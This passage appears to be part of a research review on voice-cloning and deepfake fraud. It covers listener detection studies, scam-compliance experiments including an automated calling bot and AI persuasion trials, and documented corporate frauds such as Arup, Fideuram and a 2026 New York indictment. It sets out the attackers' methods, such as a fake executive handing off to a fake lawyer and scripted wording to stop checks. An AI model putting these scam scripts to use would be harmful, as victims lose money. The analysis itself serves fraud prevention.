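- Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021), in *Hello, It's Me*, surveyed 200 people, who could tell synthetic from real about 50% of the time for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar ones. The fakes came from the software of 2021.
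- López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, tested 28 Spanish listeners on clips of Spanish celebrities. They were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not, a difference that was not significant.
- CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family* gives preliminary results from 120 listeners, who identified AI clips 63% of the time when the voice was Donald Trump's and about 73% when it belonged to Linus Sebastian, who is less famous. Some listeners judged the man instead of the sound. One called the speaker an "idiot" and concluded that it must really be Trump.

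The CREST comparison can't show that familiarity hurts detection, because Trump and Sebastian also differ in other ways, such as how much recorded speech is available to train a cloning system. A celebrity's voice is also a poor substitute for a relative's. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) found that brain responses to personally familiar voices varied more from clip to clip than responses to voices learned in the laboratory, which suggests that people store the voices of those close to them in finer detail.

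*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* comes closest to a test with friends. It used recordings and clones of the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated the recordings and clones of themselves and their friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy and competent than the real recordings. People who knew the voice rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same, and rated clones higher when they sounded more like the original.

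This suggests that friends notice flaws that strangers miss. But the participants were rating personality traits, and nobody was trying to fool them. A friend who hears a small flaw in a laboratory might miss it in a call about an arrest, or attribute it to crying. There seems to be no published experiment in which people received a call in the cloned voice of someone close to them and had to decide whether it was genuine.

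### Phone lines and live calls

There also appear to be no tests of whether phone-quality audio helps the attacker. Barrington's and López-Jareño's listeners heard clean files, in López-Jareño's case over headphones. A phone line removes much of the detail in a voice, which could hide a clone's faults but could also remove what a mother would use to recognise her son. Because poor sound gives the target an innocent explanation for anything odd, it probably helps the attacker on balance.

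*Hello, It's Me* seems to contain the only available live test, in which a synthetic voice interviewed 14 people over Zoom and none of them grew suspicious. The result is impressive for 2021 software, and the test was more realistic than asking people to label clips because the participants were busy with a conversation. With only 14 people, however, the true share who would become suspicious could be almost one in five. The participants also had no reason to know how the interviewer normally sounded, so the test covers only whether people notice that a voice is machine-made.

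There appear to be no tests of whether people can detect a swapped face in a live video call. Results from prerecorded clips are an uncertain guide to live calls. A live face swap is likely to contain more faults because it can't be redone, but a small, compressed picture in a meeting window can hide many of them, and viewers are usually paying attention to the meeting rather than looking for faults.

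### Believing the caller and obeying the caller

People who can't detect a fake can be deceived by it, but they may still refuse what the impersonator asks. Most of the employees in the Aburrous experiment turned down callers with genuine voices, and would presumably have turned down a perfect clone reading the same lines.

Improving a clone may add little to an attack's success once most targets already accept it as real. Suppose 83% of targets accept a clone as the real person, 32% of those comply, and nobody else does. Then 27% of all targets comply, and a flawless clone would raise that to 32%. These rates come from very different settings, so the result is only an illustration, but the attacker loses more targets who believe the caller and still refuse than targets who doubt the clone.

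People who don't believe a call may still comply with it. In the Arizona experiment, some entered digits anyway, though perhaps not always their real ones. Compliance rates therefore can't be inferred from detection scores, whether high or low.

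## Does a synthetic voice or face make people comply more often?

Experiments on compliance give people a request and record whether they act on it or what they say they would do. The results so far suggest that people comply about as often with a good synthetic voice as with a human stranger using the same script, and that the story affects compliance more than the voice does. Nobody seems to have measured how much more often people comply when a criminal sounds like someone they know.

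### The largest experiment

In July 2026, Heiding and colleagues published the largest experiment on scam calls so far. They recruited 4,100 people to represent US adults who use the internet and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. Participants heard one recording or read one transcript. They then rated the caller on qualities such as human-likeness, trustworthiness and persuasiveness, and said whether they would do what the caller asked.

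The scam scripts were a MasterCard call, a Gmail support call, a request for a charity donation, a family emergency involving a grandmother and the police, and a plea from a sister in distress. The AI voices came from six systems: Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. Some participants heard a human voice instead, for comparison. Four of the eight authors worked at Meta, which makes Llama, but listeners rated Sesame's voice as significantly more human-like than Llama's.

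When the recordings contained only ordinary conversation, listeners found Sesame's voice and a cloned ElevenLabs voice about as human-like as a real person's. Ratings dropped when the AI voices delivered a scam. They also dropped for transcripts of the scams, so much of the suspicion must have come from the words.

Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply with the AI scams. The figure was 36.1% for the call from the cloned sister, nearly four times the roughly 10% for the MasterCard call. The paper reports this difference as an odds ratio of 5.33, which is easy to misread as the ratio of the two percentages. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the odds for the sister call were 0.361 / 0.639 = 0.565. The odds for the MasterCard call were therefore 0.565 / 5.33 = 0.106, which converts to a probability of 0.106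 / 1.106, or about 10%.

The same conversion works for the other scripts. The results are approximate because the odds ratios come from a statistical model that may have adjusted for other variables.

| Script | Odds ratio against MasterCard | Compliance this implies | Compliance reported for one voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasterCard | 1 | about 10% | – |
| Gmail support | not significantly different | about 10% | – |
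| Charity donation | about 3 | about 24% | 32.6% (human) |
| Grandmother and police | 3.1 | about 25% | 24.1% (human) |
| Sister in distress | 5.33 | 36.1% | 36.1% (ElevenLabs clone) |

The human voice had a 32.6% compliance rate on the donation call, compared with the 24% implied for that script overall, so the AI voices may have done somewhat worse than the person. But the gap could be due to chance. Spreading 4,100 people evenly over 37 conditions leaves only about 110 in each, and a rate near a third measured on 110 people has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

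The small groups also weaken the claim that the best AI voices did as well as humans. If a human voice gets 24% of people to comply, an experiment with 110 people in each group has a good chance of detecting a difference only when the AI voice's rate is at least about 17 percentage points higher or lower. It would usually miss a five-point difference. Pooling the results for several AI voices helps, but the human group stays small.

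### Voice or story?

The cloned-sister condition had the highest compliance rate in the experiment, at 36.1%. Everyone in that condition heard the same recording, so participants had to imagine that a stranger's voice was their sister's, even if they didn't have a sister. The rate therefore measures how people respond to a sister's emergency in a convincing synthetic voice, not the effect of recognising a voice.

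The sister script also appears to have been available in only one voice. Without the same plea read by a human or a cheaper synthetic voice, the experiment can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the story. The nearest comparison is the human-voiced grandmother call, which told a different story and got 24.1%. That is 12 points lower, a difference on the edge of statistical significance for groups of this size.

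There is better evidence about how the caller's story affects compliance. Heiding and colleagues played the MasterCard, Gmail and donation scripts in the same five AI voices, so differences in compliance between those scripts can't come from the voices. Changing the script from MasterCard to a donation raised compliance from about 10% to about 24%. The request changed along with the story, though, and giving to charity over the phone is more normal than discussing a card problem with a stranger. In the Arizona experiment, people were also more likely to believe a caller who asked for something the supposed organisation might really ask for.

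The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants found the caller, whether or not they thought the caller was human. The team takes this to mean that a scam's content and delivery matter more than a perfect voice. That may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because the same person rated the caller and said whether they would comply. Anyone who has just agreed to send money is likely to describe the caller as persuasive.

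A more natural voice could also raise compliance by making the caller more persuasive. If so, a statistical model that includes ratings of both naturalness and persuasiveness will attribute most of the effect to persuasiveness, and the voice will look unimportant even though it raised compliance. Only a comparison of the randomly assigned voices can show whether the voice matters, and the groups were too small to detect a modest effect.

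*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) takes the opposite view. It ranks cloned voices and faces as the highest-impact of five categories of ways criminals create false credibility. The others include job titles, inside knowledge and fake participants on a group call. Its reason is that people detect fakes only about 55.5% of the time, and probably less often under pressure. But detection rates don't show how many more people comply, and a forged letterhead may be just as hard to spot.

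### Suspicious of everyone

Participants correctly identified 70.3% of the AI voices but only 24.3% to 45.8% of the human ones, depending on the recording. If everyone who didn't say "human" said "AI", the false-alarm rate (human voices called AI) was between 54.2% and 75.7%, so the 70.3% alone doesn't show that listeners' judgement is a useful defence. The table gives d′, which is zero for a listener who can't tell the two apart.

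| Human recording | Listeners who called it human | False alarms | d′, with a hit rate of 70.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged most accurately | 45.8% | 54.2% | 0.43 |
| Judged least accurately | 24.3% | 75.7% | −0.16 |

The negative score means that listeners called that human recording AI slightly more often than they called the AI voices AI. Bhatti and colleagues also found a d′ near zero, but their listeners mostly took AI voices for human. People's tendency to guess "AI" or "human" seems to vary with the setting much more than their ability to tell the two apart.

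Experience with AI didn't help people identify AI callers. People who had never used AI identified them 54.4% of the time and frequent users 51.2%, on a measure that probably includes transcripts. Most participants labelled the AI voices as AI, but a sixth of them would or might still have complied. In the interviews that accompanied the survey, several people told Heiding and colleagues that the sound of the AI calls made them suspicious, while the same words seemed less artificial in writing. For those people, the synthetic voice made the scam less convincing than a text message would have been.

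### What "would or might comply" is worth

The compliance figures count "unsure" as well as "yes". If half of the 36.1% were unsure, then 18% said yes. An unsure person might or might not comply in a real emergency, but many would ring their sister to check, and if she answered, the attack would fail. Counting unsure answers as successes therefore combines the third term of the chain (whether the target complies) with the fourth (whether any check stops the attack).

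All the answers were also hypothetical. Nobody lost money by saying yes or felt real fear for a sister, and nobody could question the caller, because the calls were recordings. Some of these differences would lower real compliance and others would raise it, so the 16.5% is a poor forecast of how often a live scam call succeeds. The numbers are better for comparing scripts, since the same distortions affected all of them, although perhaps not equally. A real emergency call frightens people in a way that a fake MasterCard call doesn't, and a survey may not fully capture that fear.

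*An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, which reported a 6.6% success rate for phone attacks, has a similar limit. Its phone attacks were short recordings on a tablet, impersonating a chief financial officer, Google, Amazon, PayPal and Netflix. All of them used the same ElevenLabs voice, which was a sensible way to keep the voice from affecting the comparison between stories, but it left no human voice to compare with the synthetic one.

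Differences between voices probably matter somewhat. Bhatti and colleagues cite 2023 work by Ray and others showing that a caller's accent and apparent ethnicity affect how susceptible people are to phone scams. Software that can speak in any accent would let a criminal choose the one a target trusts most, without copying a particular person's voice.

### A live AI caller

Unlike a recording, an automated caller can respond to doubts. The main test of such a caller is still that of ViKing, a bot that Figueiredo and colleagues built in 2024 from a late-2023 language model. It got 52% of the volunteers in the test to reveal secrets.

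Each volunteer, playing a secretary, took three calls in random order. Two were harmless, such as one from a courier asking for the address. In the other, the caller wanted one of three secrets, and 80 people received each version.

| Caller's story | Secret requested | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a partner company | Chief executive's direct phone number | 49 of 80 (61%) |
| Human resources | Secretary's Social Security number | 40 of 80 (50%) |
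| IT support | Secretary's username and password | 35 of 80 (44%) |

People gave up the phone number most readily, which fits the pattern that routine requests succeed more often. But the secrets were invented and the volunteers' task was to be helpful to callers, so the same bot would probably have succeeded less often with real secretaries. Only 240 of the 1,099 people who signed up were included in the analysis, and all of them had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception.

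Of the 116 people who didn't give up the secret, 48 put the caller off instead of refusing, for example by suggesting an email to the company's general address. The bot then hung up. Its instructions told it not to insist too much. A determined human might have kept going, and a more aggressive bot could have gotten the secret from more people.

Longer calls succeeded slightly less often. The researchers suggest that a longer conversation gives the target more chances to notice something wrong. A simpler explanation is that the bot ended the call as soon as it got the information it asked for, so successful calls were shorter by design. Volunteers who found the bot realistic were more likely to have been fooled by it, but they rated its realism after learning that it was a machine, and someone who had just given it a password had a reason to say it was convincing.

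ViKing's success rates are hard to apply to real life, and they are also out of date because current language models are much better than the one it used.

### Real money, but in writing

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants had a small amount of money at stake. The team, from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, gave them a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text chat with an AI (Claude Opus 4.6), one of 18 professional fundraisers, or, as a control, an AI that talked about something unrelated. Participants weren't told whether they were chatting with a person.

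The AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence compared with the control chat, while the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. With 2,888 people in the experiment, the 14.7 pence gap is much too large to attribute to chance.

Most of that gap came from the size of the gifts. The AI got six percentage points more people to give than the fundraisers did, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. In fraud terms, the AI raised the loss per success more than the compliance rate. A scam experiment that recorded only whether people paid would miss much of an effect like this.

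This result is weak evidence about synthetic voices, because everyone was typing. The same team's experiments on political opinions suggest that the AI's advantage may shrink on the phone. In those experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for champion debaters, and the AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 claims and was as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. Speaking 294 words takes about two minutes, and few people would listen to a caller that long without interrupting, so a phone call would impose much the same limit.

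It is still worrying that a speaking AI, if it did as well as a champion debater, would do better than most people who work in scam call centres. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested the speed limit on opinions, not donations, so whether the AI would still have beaten the fundraisers is unknown. The £1 was also a gift from the researchers, the charity was real, and the request did not depend on impersonating anyone.

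The effect on donations had disappeared when the team offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later. The loss hardly matters to a criminal, who needs to persuade the target only until the transfer goes through.

A little evidence suggests that AI can still persuade people when it speaks instead of writing. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people spoke with an AI that replied in a synthetic voice, in clips of at most 30 seconds, or about 75 words at normal speaking speed. The AI tried to change their opinion on a debating topic, and their opinions shifted significantly more than after a control conversation. However, participants could also read a transcript as they talked, so it is unclear how much the voice contributed, and there was no human speaker for comparison.

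### Faces

No published experiment seems to have measured whether people comply more often with a synthetic face on a video call. The closest large body of research compares ordinary video with text in politics. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) reported that people found political videos more believable than written versions of the same content, but the videos were only slightly better at changing minds. Wittenberg told MIT News that researchers needed to understand how people respond to video before they could work out how to counter deepfakes.

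The gain in believability from video may carry over to fraud better than the lack of gain in persuasion does. A political video has to change what someone thinks about a policy, and seeing the speaker's face adds few new reasons to agree. A fake video call only has to make the employee believe that the person on the screen is the finance chief, because she will then comply with the finance chief's authority.

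There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Wittenberg and colleagues compared video with text, but an attacker with a good voice clone would be choosing between a video call and a phone call. Adding a face to a familiar voice may make the caller only slightly more believable. The viewers in the study also watched recorded clips instead of taking part in a live call. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another study in which attentive, non-judgmental listening over video did not make a persuader more effective, which is some evidence that seeing a sympathetic face does not have a large effect by itself.

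*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) separated the effect of a synthetic face from that of a synthetic voice by comparing four versions of one recorded lesson: the original, one with a synthetic face, one with synthetic narration, and one with both. Any difference in how viewers responded had to come from the face or the voice, because the lesson was the same. But the lesson didn't ask viewers to do anything, so the study can't show whether either makes people comply more often. Testing the same four versions of a request to move money would show this.

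So far, the main evidence that fake video raises compliance comes from individual crimes, which are hard to interpret because the criminals used several methods at once. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* finds all five of its categories of false credibility in the Hong Kong deepfake call, including staged colleagues and inside detail. The employee transferred the money after facing all five, so the case can't show which of them the employee would have resisted.

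### A relative's voice on the phone

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) was a small study of scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice, apparently from the volunteer's own number. The paper reports that the cloned voice and familiar number together were highly persuasive. Participants thought the method would work best in a scam about a family emergency, and the only immediate defence they could see was a code word agreed in advance.

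This is the right situation to study, and judging by the title, the reactions seem genuine. But the researchers analysed what people said about the experience and did not count how many would have been fooled with and without the clone. Seven calls would also be too few to estimate a compliance rate reliably, since the true rate could be as low as about 60% even if all seven people had complied.

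The calls with a cloned voice also appeared to come from a familiar number. Nobody received a call with only one of the two, so it isn't clear how much the voice mattered. When a phone shows a call from "Mum", most people have decided who is speaking before they hear a word. A stranger using Mum's number and their own voice might have done quite well for the first few seconds, and a perfect clone calling from an unknown number might have gone unanswered.

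### The missing trial

An experiment to answer this question would need one script and four kinds of call. For example, an employee could get a call from someone who gives the name of a colleague, Sam, and asks for a login code. The researchers would randomly choose who speaks.

| | Real speech | Cloned speech |
|---|---|---|
| Voice the target knows | Sam makes the call | A clone of Sam |
| Voice the target doesn't know | A stranger who says he is Sam | A clone of the stranger, who says he is Sam |

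The most important comparison, between the clone of Sam's voice and the stranger's real voice, shows how much cloning helps a criminal who previously had to bluff in his own voice. Comparing the stranger's real voice with its clone shows whether synthetic speech makes people less willing to comply when they don't recognize the voice. Comparing Sam's real voice with its clone shows how much attackers could still gain from better software.

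Each existing experiment covers one part of this table. The Aburrous experiment used real, familiar voices, and 32% of employees gave their banking details to colleagues they knew. Bullée's callers were real strangers and got 46% compliance. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* used clones of familiar voices. The results can't be compared directly because the stories, requests and targets all differed. For example, the strangers succeeded more often than the colleagues, but they asked people to install a program, while the colleagues asked for bank passwords.

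Researchers can keep the words the same by using recorded or scripted calls. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of medical advice from AI, used advice written beforehand and delivered the same content in a warm, human-like synthetic voice and a flat, mechanical one. Each of its 81 participants judged eight cases, giving 648 judgements. A scam experiment can't reuse participants in this way, because anyone who has fallen for one fake call will be on guard for the next.

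It would therefore need many people, and how many depends on the size of the effect. For a standard test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates.

| Compliance with a stranger's voice | Compliance with a familiar clone | People needed in each group |
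|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 36% | about 40 |

A friend's name raised the success rate among the Indiana students from 16% to 72%. If a familiar voice had an effect close to that size, an experiment with a few dozen people would be enough to show it, and a single university department could easily run one. Detecting a two-point rise would take about 15,000 people across the four groups, and more calls than that, since some people won't pick up. A rise from 10% to 12% would still be worth detecting, because it would give criminals a fifth more successes for the same number of conversations.

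Large employers could measure whether a cloned voice makes people comply more often. Walmart sent simulated phishing emails to more than 50,000 staff, and a company that already runs such tests could ask some managers for permission to clone their voices. A workplace trial would also avoid the worst ethical problem, which is frightening people with a realistic family-emergency call when they had no chance to consent. But the result would apply to calls from colleagues, not relatives, because few employees know their manager's voice as well as a grandmother knows her grandson's, and few would feel the same panic.

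A familiar voice might also make people less likely to check, so the researchers would have to record what people did both during and after the call. If an employee reads out the code and then phones Sam to mention it, the security team has a chance to cancel the login.

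## What happened in documented deepfake frauds?

Without that trial, the best evidence about people with real money to lose comes from a few crimes that police, prosecutors, insurers, journalists or the companies themselves have described in detail. Attackers got money in four of the seven cases below, and employees stopped them in the other three. The attackers usually combined a fake voice or face with written messages, a cover story and a demand for secrecy, so the cases are better evidence of how these frauds work than of how much the fake contributed.

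### The UK energy firm, 2019

The first widely reported case dates from March 2019. The chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone he believed was the head of its German parent company. The caller asked him to pay a supplier in Hungary within the hour, and he sent €220,000. The Wall Street Journal reported the case that August, based on an interview with Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud specialist at the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. Neither the company nor the executive has been named.

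The fraudsters phoned three times. On the second call they claimed that the parent company had already reimbursed the money, and on the third they asked for another payment. The executive did not pay again because the refund had still not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number. According to the Washington Post, the impostor was still demanding to speak to him while he was on the phone with his real boss.

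The executive thought the request strange but said he recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Calling his boss back before paying would have exposed the fraud, but the one-hour deadline discouraged him from doing so. The money moved from Hungary to Mexico and then elsewhere. The insurer, Euler Hermes, paid the claim.

### Arup, 2024

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the UK-based chief financial officer (CFO). The employee suspected phishing. The attackers then invited the employee to a video conference in which the CFO and other colleagues seemed to take part.

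After the meeting settled their doubts, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. About a week after the first contact, the employee checked with head office and learned that the transaction did not exist. Hong Kong police described the case in February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

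Baron Chan, the senior superintendent who briefed reporters, said he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices, although people often retell the case as a live deepfake call. The South China Morning Post reported that the figures on screen asked the employee to give a self-introduction but did not otherwise interact. They gave instructions, and the meeting ended abruptly. The attackers then kept in touch through messages, emails and one-to-one video calls, and it is unclear whether anyone spoke live in those calls.

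If the police are right, the criminals did not have to hold a conversation behind a swapped face, because they chose a setting in which a junior employee would expect to listen while senior people talked. The case is therefore not evidence that criminals could hold such a conversation in early 2024.

The employee was right to be suspicious at first and could have made the check that eventually exposed the fraud from the start, but the meeting made it seem unnecessary. This is the clearest example of synthetic media discouraging a later check as well as gaining compliance. However, nobody can know whether an ordinary phone call from a confident stranger would have reassured the same employee.

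### Fideuram, 2026

Fideuram is the private bank of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) dates the message to 23 February, citing a seizure decree from a Milan court. The impostor asked for urgent transfers for a deal abroad, saying that technical problems prevented Intesa from making them itself.

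The sum was close to €100 million, which Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) describes as normal for this kind of operation at a bank that manages €450 billion. Molesini then got a phone call from a man who seemed to be the managing partner of the Italian arm of A&O Shearman, an international law firm. Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm contained the account details. On the chairman's instructions, Fideuram's finance director sent about €95 million, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

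Fideuram's internal controls then raised the alarm, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). A Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, and Milan prosecutors later traced another €13 million to a bank in Portugal. At least €36 million is missing and was apparently converted into cryptocurrency. The totals are approximate, because these figures leave about €6 million unexplained and La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* puts the loss at €39.5 million.

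Involving a second person in the payment did not help, because the finance director could confirm only that the chairman wanted the transfers, which was true. Messina's identity needed checking, but apparently nobody reached him through a channel the attackers did not control. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation.

It is less certain than the headlines imply that the attackers cloned a voice. They seem to have impersonated Messina only in writing, so the only voice they could have cloned is the lawyer's. Most of the coverage draws on one reconstruction by the newspaper Corriere della Sera. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) adds two unnamed sources, who said that the callers had used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice. Both banks declined to comment to Reuters. Neither Reuters nor il Giornale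 explains how investigators established that the voice was synthetic or mentions a recording.

The known facts are that someone phoned, Molesini took him for a lawyer he knew, and the real lawyer was not involved. A voice clone is the most likely explanation, since lawyers who speak at conferences leave plenty of audio online and few criminals can mimic a particular voice on demand. But a caller with a roughly similar voice might also have succeeded, because Molesini already believed that Messina was arranging a deal. In Barrington's experiment, listeners with no such expectation accepted a similar-sounding stranger about one time in nine, which could be enough for a gang that tries many targets.

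Milan prosecutors are investigating two more bank frauds in which they suspect voice cloning. According to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026), a manager at one bank authorised about €24 million in May, and a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Investigators have recovered part of the money in both cases and have not linked the three inquiries.

### The New York indictment, 2026

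On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took more than $129 million from companies in the US and elsewhere. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) lists their arrests in Spain and the UK in June, August and September. Extradition requests are pending, and the charges are unproven.

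The most detailed summary is Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). Between 2024 and 2026, prosecutors allege, the conspirators worked in this order:

1. Someone posing as the chief executive contacted an employee and asked for help with a confidential transaction.
2. The conspirators imitated the chief executive's voice or image on calls.
3. The fake chief executive told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm who were supposedly working on the deal.
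4. One of those lawyers, also an impostor, told the employee to wire a large sum to an account the conspirators controlled.

The Associated Press' *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) reports that the three people charged often targeted accounting departments. Once the money arrived, they allegedly converted it into cryptocurrency.

Prosecutors call the technology "super intelligence" and have not named any tool, while news outlets call it AI. Voice-cloning and face-swapping software that has been available for years would be enough for the alleged method.

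The handover to a lawyer probably gave the fraudsters a reason for secrecy and a way to supply bank details without arousing suspicion. It probably also reduced how long the chief executive's fake voice or face had to withstand questioning, because the longer conversations were with someone the employee had never met. Prosecutors say that one defendant mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which included wording to stop employees discussing the matter with colleagues. That wording was meant to prevent checks after the call.

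An employee at a Missouri hospital system is unlikely to know a particular London lawyer's voice, so cloning it would have added little. Fideuram's chairman, however, knew the lawyer. The two schemes are otherwise similar, but that may only mean that many fraudsters use the same script, and New York prosecutors have not listed an Italian bank among the victims they describe.

### Ferrari, WPP and LastPass

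In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but were sent from an unfamiliar number. They mentioned a big acquisition and a confidentiality agreement. Bloomberg reported that a caller then spoke in a convincing imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent and asked for help with a currency transaction. The executive noticed slight mechanical tones, said he needed to verify the caller's identity, and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up.

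In May 2024, the Guardian reported a more elaborate attempt against the advertising group WPP. Fraudsters opened a WhatsApp account with a public photo of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of WPP's agencies. In the meeting they used a voice clone of another senior executive, along with YouTube footage, and impersonated Read off camera through the chat window. They asked the agency head to set up a new business, in an attempt to get money and personal details. Read credited the vigilance of staff, including the executive concerned, with stopping it, but did not describe how they detected the fraud.

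In April 2024, LastPass, which makes password-management software, reported that an employee had received WhatsApp calls, texts and at least one voicemail from someone impersonating its chief executive with a cloned voice. The employee found the use of WhatsApp odd and the urgency suspicious. The employee ignored the messages and told the security team, so the quality of the clone hardly mattered.

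At Ferrari, the voice raised suspicion, but the personal question ended the call. None of the three companies reported that software had detected the fake. An informal app and an urgent request in a senior executive's name alerted the LastPass employee. Both signs were also present at Fideuram, where the payment still went through, so a warning sign that exposes one attack may not expose another.

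### The cases compared

| Case | First contact | What the fake voice or video did | Money sent | What exposed or stopped it | Public evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK energy firm, 2019 | Phone call from the "parent company's chief executive" | Imitated a boss the target knew | €220,000 | No refund arrived, and a later call came from an Austrian number | Target recognised the voice; insurer inferred that it was cloned |
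| Arup, 2024 | Message from the "finance chief" | Overcame doubts about the message | About $25.6 million | Employee asked head office, after paying | Police statements; company confirmed fake voices and images |
| Fideuram, 2026 | WhatsApp message from the "parent company's chief executive" | Imitated a lawyer who backed up the message | About €95 million, over half recovered | Internal controls, after paying | Unnamed sources and press accounts |
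| New York indictment, 2024–2026 | Contact from the "chief executive" | Imitated executives and, allegedly, lawyers | Over $129 million alleged | Not made public | Prosecutors' allegation, untested at trial |
| Ferrari, 2024 | WhatsApp messages from the "chief executive" | Imitated the chief executive on a call | None | Question about a recommended book | Press account of what the target heard |
| WPP, 2024 | WhatsApp account of the "chief executive" | Imitated another executive in an online meeting | None | Staff vigilance, not described further | Chief executive's internal email |
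| LastPass, 2024 | WhatsApp calls, texts and voicemail | Imitated the chief executive | None | Employee ignored and reported the messages | Voicemail; company statement |

In all four successful frauds, the attackers posed as someone senior to the target or as an executive of the parent company, and asked for a payment that the target had the power to make or arrange. In the Arup and Fideuram cases, the fake voice or video followed a written message and seemed to confirm it. An employee who gets a strange message and then hears a familiar voice repeat it may feel that they have checked the message, even though the attackers supplied both.

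### The same script before voice cloning

Criminals used this script before cloned voices were common. The Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont, which il Giornale lists among earlier victims, lost about €18 million. According to Indian press reports from January 2019, the head of its Indian subsidiary received emails from someone posing as the group's chief executive and then joined a series of conference calls about a secret acquisition in China. Several people on the calls played roles, including those of the chief executive and a Swiss lawyer. The money went to Hong Kong. The reports don't mention AI, and the fraudsters seem to have relied on actors and lookalike email addresses.

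In 2015 and 2016, a gang impersonated the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, in phone and video calls to rich and powerful people. For the video calls, one member wore a silicone mask instead of using software to fake the minister's face, and sat in a room made up to look like a ministry office. The gang asked for money to free hostages in the Middle East and took tens of millions of euros. In 2025, fraudsters impersonated Italy's defence minister with a similar story and got nearly €1 million from Massimo Moratti, the former president of the football club Inter Milan. Reuters reports that they used AI to mimic the minister's voice. The Italian authorities recovered the money.

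These older frauds are a useful baseline for what happens to the money, but they reveal little about how often targets comply, because nobody knows how many people either kind of gang approached. Tecnimont lost about 70% as much as Arup, even though its attackers had no digital copies of the people they impersonated. Large losses alone are therefore weak evidence that AI made the attacks more convincing. The gang in the French case needed a mask, a set and an on-camera performer. By 2024, criminals could get a similar effect with public footage and cheap software.

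### How anyone knows that AI was used

When the real executive or lawyer denies involvement, that is good evidence that someone impersonated them, but it doesn't show how. A victim could report that "it was his voice" after hearing a voice clone, a talented mimic, a stranger who sounded similar, or edited recordings of real speech.

A saved recording is the best starting point for investigating a suspected deepfake call, because a specialist can compare it with the impersonated person's real speech and look for signs of synthesis. LastPass had a voicemail to examine, so the evidence for its failed attack is stronger than the evidence in the €95 million case. Most phone calls leave only a log. Companies could learn more from these attacks by keeping the audio of suspicious calls where the law allows, but targets who trust the caller have no reason to start recording.

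Evidence from the attackers' side would be stronger still, such as a trained voice model on a suspect's laptop, payments to a cloning service, or messages in which the gang discusses the fake. So would a detailed confession, especially if it included facts that investigators could check. None of the seven cases has yet produced such evidence in public. The New York case may do so if it goes to trial, because prosecutors will probably have to explain what "super intelligence" refers to. The handwritten lawyer script they describe is evidence of deception, but it suggests a person reading lines and fits an ordinary phone call as well as it fits a deepfake.

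An indictment also requires less proof than a conviction. A US grand jury decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the defendants committed the crimes, usually after hearing only the prosecution's side. The charges include wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering, none of which requires AI, so a conviction would not prove that the voices were cloned unless the evidence at trial dealt with that question.

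In the 2019 energy case, the public evidence that the voice was cloned is mainly the executive's impression and Kirsch's judgement. Kirsch's employer sold fraud insurance and benefited from stories about a frightening new kind of crime, but it also had to pay the claim, which gave it a reason to look for other explanations. A human mimic remains a serious possibility, especially since live voice conversion was much harder to use in 2019 than it is now.

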